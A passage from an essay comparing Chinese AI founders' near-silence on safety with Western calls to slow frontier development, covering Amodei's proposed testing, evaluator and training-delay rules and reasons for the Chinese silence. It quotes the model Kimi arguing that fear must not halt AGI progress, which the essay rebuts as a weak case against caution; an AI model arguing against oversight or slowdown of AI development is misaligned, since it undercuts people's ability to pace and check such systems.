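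Other founders have shown unease without drawing the same conclusion. Yan reportedly said that strong models scare the people who make them, though the wording and occasion are unconfirmed. At AGI-Next, Yang Zhilin quoted an answer from Kimi, his company's model, on why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi answered that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. This is a weak argument against caution, because a developer can slow down or test more without giving up AGI.

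### The Western calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out possible legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block dangerous training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

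None of the Chinese founders proposes anything similar in the statements above. Amodei and Tang both take the safety of advanced models seriously, but they differ most on self-improvement. Amodei wants a delay before AI speeds up its own development, while Tang lists full self-training as a goal.

Western safety talk can serve company interests too. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford evaluators and assessments more easily than small ones, and a leader who describes a product as dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities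 by a median of only two to three days.

The objection is a good reason to look at what the companies do as well as what their leaders say, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that the leaders don't believe in it. Amodei's proposals would restrict Anthropic too, since the government could block its training runs. Chinese founders also have commercial reasons to say little about danger, especially when they are selling cheap models that anyone can download.

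### Possible reasons for the silence

Whether safety comes up depends a good deal on the interviewer's agenda. Lee wasn't asked about it, but people from Chinese labs do discuss it when an interviewer gives them the chance. In *First Chinese LLM to IPO*, Shao interviews Zixuan Li, who runs Zhipu's chat API services and global partnerships. The chapter list shows nearly three minutes on how China talks about AI safety "(or doesn't)". That is short, but it shows that safety can fit into a conversation about business.

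A business readership is a weaker explanation. LatePost reported Tang's letter, and LateTalk carried Wang's account of misuse, so neither the outlet nor Cheng's podcast avoids safety altogether. Readers deciding what a company is worth also have reason to care about safety, because a serious accident or a regulator's order could cost the company much of its value. The readership may still affect which risks come first, and in January 2025 the most urgent question about 01.AI was whether it would survive.

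Distance from the frontier probably matters too, because people who think they are behind may see catastrophic risk as a problem for those ahead. Tang warned the AGI-Next audience that the gap with American models might be widening. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said that serving customers used most of what his team had. That leaves little for any research, including safety research.

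Several speakers at the summit thought China was too cautious. Yao Shunyu of Tencent wanted more people to make "very risky bets" on new ideas. Lin admired American investors who kept backing early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents. Both men thought a country that wants to catch up needs to take more risks.

The timing of Tang's letter fits this explanation, because Zhipu was then approaching the top of the rankings. But a lab can talk about the dangers of AGI without being near it. OpenAI put safety into its charter in 2018, when its models were far weaker than any that Zhipu now sells.

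The effect of press limits is harder to assess. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has spent years trying to bury the subject of job loss, which could explain why a reporter would not follow up on Lee's remark. But Chen raised job loss at a government-backed conference, and official guidance mentions loss of control. Censorship is a more plausible reason for silence about the content rules, because a founder could not discuss them frankly without discussing censorship. There is no direct evidence that censorship affected the Lee interview.

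Founders may also see regulation as the state's task. Chinese companies already need official clearance for public chatbots, so a founder could treat safety as compliance and leave the rest to officials. This view may well be common, but Lee doesn't express it to Cheng, and Chen gave companies a duty of their own when he called them defenders. Amodei also wants the state to regulate AI and has written at length about how it should.
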